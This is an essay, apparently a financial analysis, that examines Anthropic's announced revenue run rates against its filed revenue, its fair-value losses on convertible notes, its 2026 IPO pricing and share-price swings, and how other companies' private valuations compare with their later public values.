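Anthropic's run rate has two parts, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains:

run rate = 13 × usage fees of the past 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The table compares three of these run rates with the closest revenue figure in the accounts.

| Announced run rate | Filed revenue | Run rate ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
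| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $4.6 billion for the year | 1.96 |
| Over $47 billion, late May 2026 | $46.2 billion (second quarter × 4) | About 1.02 |
| $81 billion, end of October 2026 | $67.8 billion (third quarter × 4) | 1.19 |

Fast growth over the year accounts for the first gap, which looks the worst. The $9 billion figure was far too low as a forecast. It implied $2.25 billion a quarter, but Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

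The May figure is the fairest one to compare with the second-quarter figure. It covers 28 days ending in late May, so both periods are centred on the middle of that month and growth shouldn't push the two figures far apart. They differ by about 2%. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter, slightly below the actual $11.6 billion.

The October figure is harder to judge. It covers 28 days that fall about two months after the middle of the third quarter, so growth of 9% a month would explain the whole gap. But the run rate rose only from $65 billion in July to about $71 billion at the end of September, then rose by $10 billion in the last month before the listing. If customers keep spending at October's rate, fourth-quarter revenue should be about $20 billion. A much lower figure would mean October was unusual.

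Ehsan lists Anthropic's warnings that nobody outside the company has verified its run rate, that the figure can swing with holidays, and that it can include money from customers who turn out to have broken the usage rules. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. The revenue was real, but an investor who expects Anthropic to cut these customers off might not want to pay many times their spending.

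On the whole, Anthropic's announced figures stand up well, but the company may be a poor guide to other startups. It sent its draft prospectus to the SEC within days of announcing the $47 billion, so it knew that people would soon be able to check. Most founders who announce an ARR figure have no upcoming filing that would let people check it.

### How a rising share price produced an $80.7 billion loss

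Suppose a startup borrows $100 million by issuing a convertible note, which the lender can exchange for 10 million shares worth $10 each. A new funding round then raises the share price to $30, so the lender can claim shares worth $300 million. If the startup carries the note at fair value, it has to record the $200 million increase in what it owes as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

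Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, traces $72.4 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, which the company attributes partly to when customers paid and when it paid suppliers.

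So the more investors would pay for Anthropic's shares, the more money it appeared to lose. The same rise in share price can appear as a profit in an investor's accounts. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, according to Ehsan.

The loss is partly real, because in the example the lender gets shares worth $300 million for $100 million, and the other shareholders give up part of the company to provide them. But they would have given up just as much by selling 10 million ordinary shares at $10, and the accounts would have shown no loss. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's notes as converted for practical purposes. Once a note has become shares, later price changes no longer affect the company's profit.

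Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If Anthropic had been growing its revenue by selling far below cost, it should have spent much more of that money. The comparison omits some costs, such as the interest accruing on the Broadcom notes.

Fast growth can raise costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which cost considerably more than capacity under its long-term contracts, and $2 billion on matching donations. Without the donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million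 compared with the second quarter.

Anthropic is replacing expensive short-term computing with long commitments, and about $70 billion in payments under those commitments falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can easily pay it from its cash, but it has to keep growing to afford the payments due in later years.

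### From $965 billion to a price on the stock exchange

In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, press reports gave a target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and some investors predicted $2.4 trillion. The banks started lower, with a range of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price to $83 and the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million.

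Anthropic's public offering came to $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion that went to selling shareholders. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. With the extra shares the underwriters could sell, the total reached $119.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

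At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting the roughly 13 billion shares that already existed, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted". The fully diluted count is roughly 18 billion because it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with options. News reports switched between the two counts. When the price touched $75.61 on 24 November, Anthropic's market value dipped to $999.5 billion, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). The share price was only 9% below the offer price, but the company's value appears to have fallen by a third if that figure is compared with the fully diluted $1.5 trillion of six days earlier.

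If the May valuation of $965 billion was also fully diluted, the offer price valued the company, before the new money, at about 1.45 times its May valuation. Reported revenue had grown faster, so the public offer was cheaper relative to revenue. Investors in the offering paid about 18.5 times the revenue run rate, compared with at most 21 times in May.

The table uses the fully diluted count throughout.

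| 2026 | Share price | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.02 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | About $121 | $2.19 trillion |
| 4 December, early trading | $114.44 | $2.07 trillion |

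The first trade was 34% above the offer price. By that measure, Anthropic and the selling shareholders had given up $28 billion by selling investors 980 million shares at $83 each. Five days later, those investors were losing money.

Some of the fall in Anthropic's shares had little to do with the company. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Anthropic's second day of trading, and the Nasdaq had lost 17.9% since early October (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The drop on 24 November is harder to explain. Anthropic's shares had missed a rally in AI stocks the day before, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause.

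Anthropic's shares recovered just as quickly. They gained almost 16% on 30 November alone and closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They rose another 8.3% on 3 December to a record close, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The next morning they reached $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the opening, the same newspaper reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

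### What a listing tests

A listing removes the error that Gornall and Strebulaev measured, because the newest investors usually give up their better class of share. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two share classes with a claim on the company's value have identical rights except for voting and conversion. As far as the contract terms go, it is then reasonable to value the company by multiplying the price of one share by the number of shares.

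Doubters can also trade on their view. According to Inquisitr, traders exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts on Anthropic's shares by noon on 24 November and were split over whether the price would fall further or recover.

But the public offering, including the underwriters' extra shares, covered only about 1.1 billion of the 13 billion existing shares, or 8.5%. Most other shareholders can't sell until their lockups end, so Miller's argument about optimists still partly applies. In the earlier example of a hundred investors, ten shares sold for about $91 each. If a lockup then ends and another forty shares come onto the market, the price drops to about $51, even though nobody has changed their mind.

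The drop would be smaller if the locked-up shareholders are themselves optimistic and keep their shares, or if investors see the date coming and pay less in advance. Even so, Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, thinks that insider sales and the end of the lockups could decide whether the recovery lasts. Ertimur and colleagues found that newly listed companies report unusually high accruals around that time, which is a reason to read the next set of accounts carefully.

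Some early buyers have reasons unrelated to value. Underwriters usually set the offer price below where they expect the shares to trade, so an investor may ask for shares just to sell them on the first day. The seven partners that bought $26 billion of stock include suppliers that earn money when Anthropic spends. Funds that copy an index have to buy whatever it contains, and Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq-100. *IPO-Absturz vergessen*, a German market report, says this could push the price up further.

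Public investors also get little power over how Anthropic spends money. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. A shareholder who thinks the company has promised too much money to computing suppliers can sell but can't replace the managers. But this arrangement also makes it easier for the founders to ignore a bad quarter. In Stein's terms, they can give the current share price a low weight, as long as they don't need to sell more shares soon.

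### Private prices and what followed

Other companies' last private valuations can also be tested. The first three in the table work mainly or partly in AI, and the last two sell design and office software.

| Company | Last private valuation | Value at listing or sale | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $23 billion (November 2024) | $23 billion (March 2025) | About $41 billion (end of 2025) |
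| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.25 trillion (February 2026) | $1.77 trillion (June 2026) | About $1.4 trillion (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | $965 billion (May 2026) | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | About $2.2 trillion (3 December 2026) |
| Figma | $12.5 billion (2024) | $19.3 billion (July 2025) | About $22 billion (end of 2025) |
| Airtable | $11.7 billion (December 2021) | $1.28 billion (2026) | Sold |

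The later values for CoreWeave, Anthropic and Figma are their listing values adjusted for the change in share price, assuming a constant number of shares. The later value for SpaceX is a rougher estimate. Its shares fell almost 13% soon after the market opened on 5 August, erasing $210 billion, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. That implies a market value of about $1.4 trillion after the fall, possibly based on fewer shares than the $1.77 trillion figure.

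All three AI companies went public at or above their last private valuations. But each did so within about six months of that valuation, so it had little time to go out of date. Airtable's valuation was more than four years old and dated from a time of very low interest rates, when investors expected online office software to keep growing quickly. The table is therefore better evidence that valuations go out of date than that investors judge AI companies well.

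Airtable sold for $1.28 billion, which was 89% below its peak valuation and less than the roughly $1.4 billion it had raised from investors. With ordinary liquidation preferences, those investors have first claim on the whole sale price, and common stockholders get nothing unless the buyer or the investors agree to set something aside for them. Investors valued Miro, an online whiteboard company, at $17.5 billion in January 2022, even more than Airtable at its peak.

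Figma shows that a company from the same boom can do well. Investors valued the design software company at $10 billion in 2021, and a year later Adobe agreed to buy it for $20 billion but dropped the deal when regulators objected. Figma later listed at a valuation close to Adobe's offer. Its shares rose from $33 to $115.50 on the first day but were below $40 by the end of the year. The first day's closing price therefore overstated the company's value a few months later by about three times.

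CoreWeave, by contrast, had hoped to sell its shares for $47 to $55 but had to accept $40, and they closed at $40 on the first day. Three months later they traded above $180. The first-day close exactly matched the private valuation of $23 billion but was almost no help in predicting the later price.

A table of listings also leaves out companies that don't list. Suppose investors have valued ten companies at $1 billion each, but in a public market four would be worth $1.5 billion each and six would be worth $500 million each. If only the four more valuable companies list, the average listing is 50% above the last private valuation, even though the ten together would have been 10% below it.

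Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, and Firmus, which builds AI data centres, both postponed or withdrew planned listings, so their private valuations remain untested. A company's valuation can still rise after a withdrawal. In October 2025, the AI chipmaker Cerebras withdrew its first planned listing, days after raising private money at a valuation of $8.1 billion. Four months later, private investors valued it at about $23 billion.

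Some weak companies cannot delay an exit, and most of the unicorns that exited in the third quarter of 2026 accepted less than their last private valuation.

### Can public investors price an AI company?

*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery". On this view, the price reflected excitement on the first day and what calmer investors would pay in the days that followed. Analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive. None of these firms was among the 22 underwriters, so they had less reason than most to defend the offer price.

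The analyst's comment was soon out of date, since the shares were at a record high less than two weeks later. The price rose 68%, from the low of $73.85 to the high of $124.17, while Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts. This is strong evidence for doubting that public investors can value such a company.

Even so, a swing of this size needn't be irrational. Most of Anthropic's value depends on revenue many years away, and small changes in expected growth compound. If investors expect revenue to grow by 40% a year for ten years, then raise that to 47.5%, the revenue they expect in year ten rises by about 68%. Nobody knows Anthropic's growth rate for the next decade to within seven percentage points, so careful investors could disagree or change their minds by that much after a good week for the industry.

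Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that a value of $965 billion required a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Data on computing suggested a margin of about 44% in the second quarter, so the margin requirement looked plausible. If the margin were below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. Accounts can show the actual margin within a year, but no disclosure can confirm the 2030 revenue, which would require growth of 50% to 60% a year from the third-quarter level.

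Private investors face the same uncertainty, with fewer people checking their work. In about two weeks, the public market replaced a single valuation of $965 billion with a range of $1.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion, which better reflects how little anyone knows.

### OpenAI's turn

PitchBook expected investors to judge OpenAI against Anthropic's margins. OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft S-1 by the summer. Its March round valued it at $852 billion, which was still its latest valuation when Fortune (2026) compared the two companies in June. By October it was seeking a valuation of $1.43 trillion.

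Investors can now compare that figure with Anthropic's share price. OpenAI had a net run rate of almost $50 billion in September. It would be worth about $925 billion at the 18.5 times run rate that investors paid in Anthropic's offering, and $1.35 trillion at the 27 times they paid on 3 December. The difference comes entirely from the multiple, since both calculations assume the same OpenAI revenue and costs.
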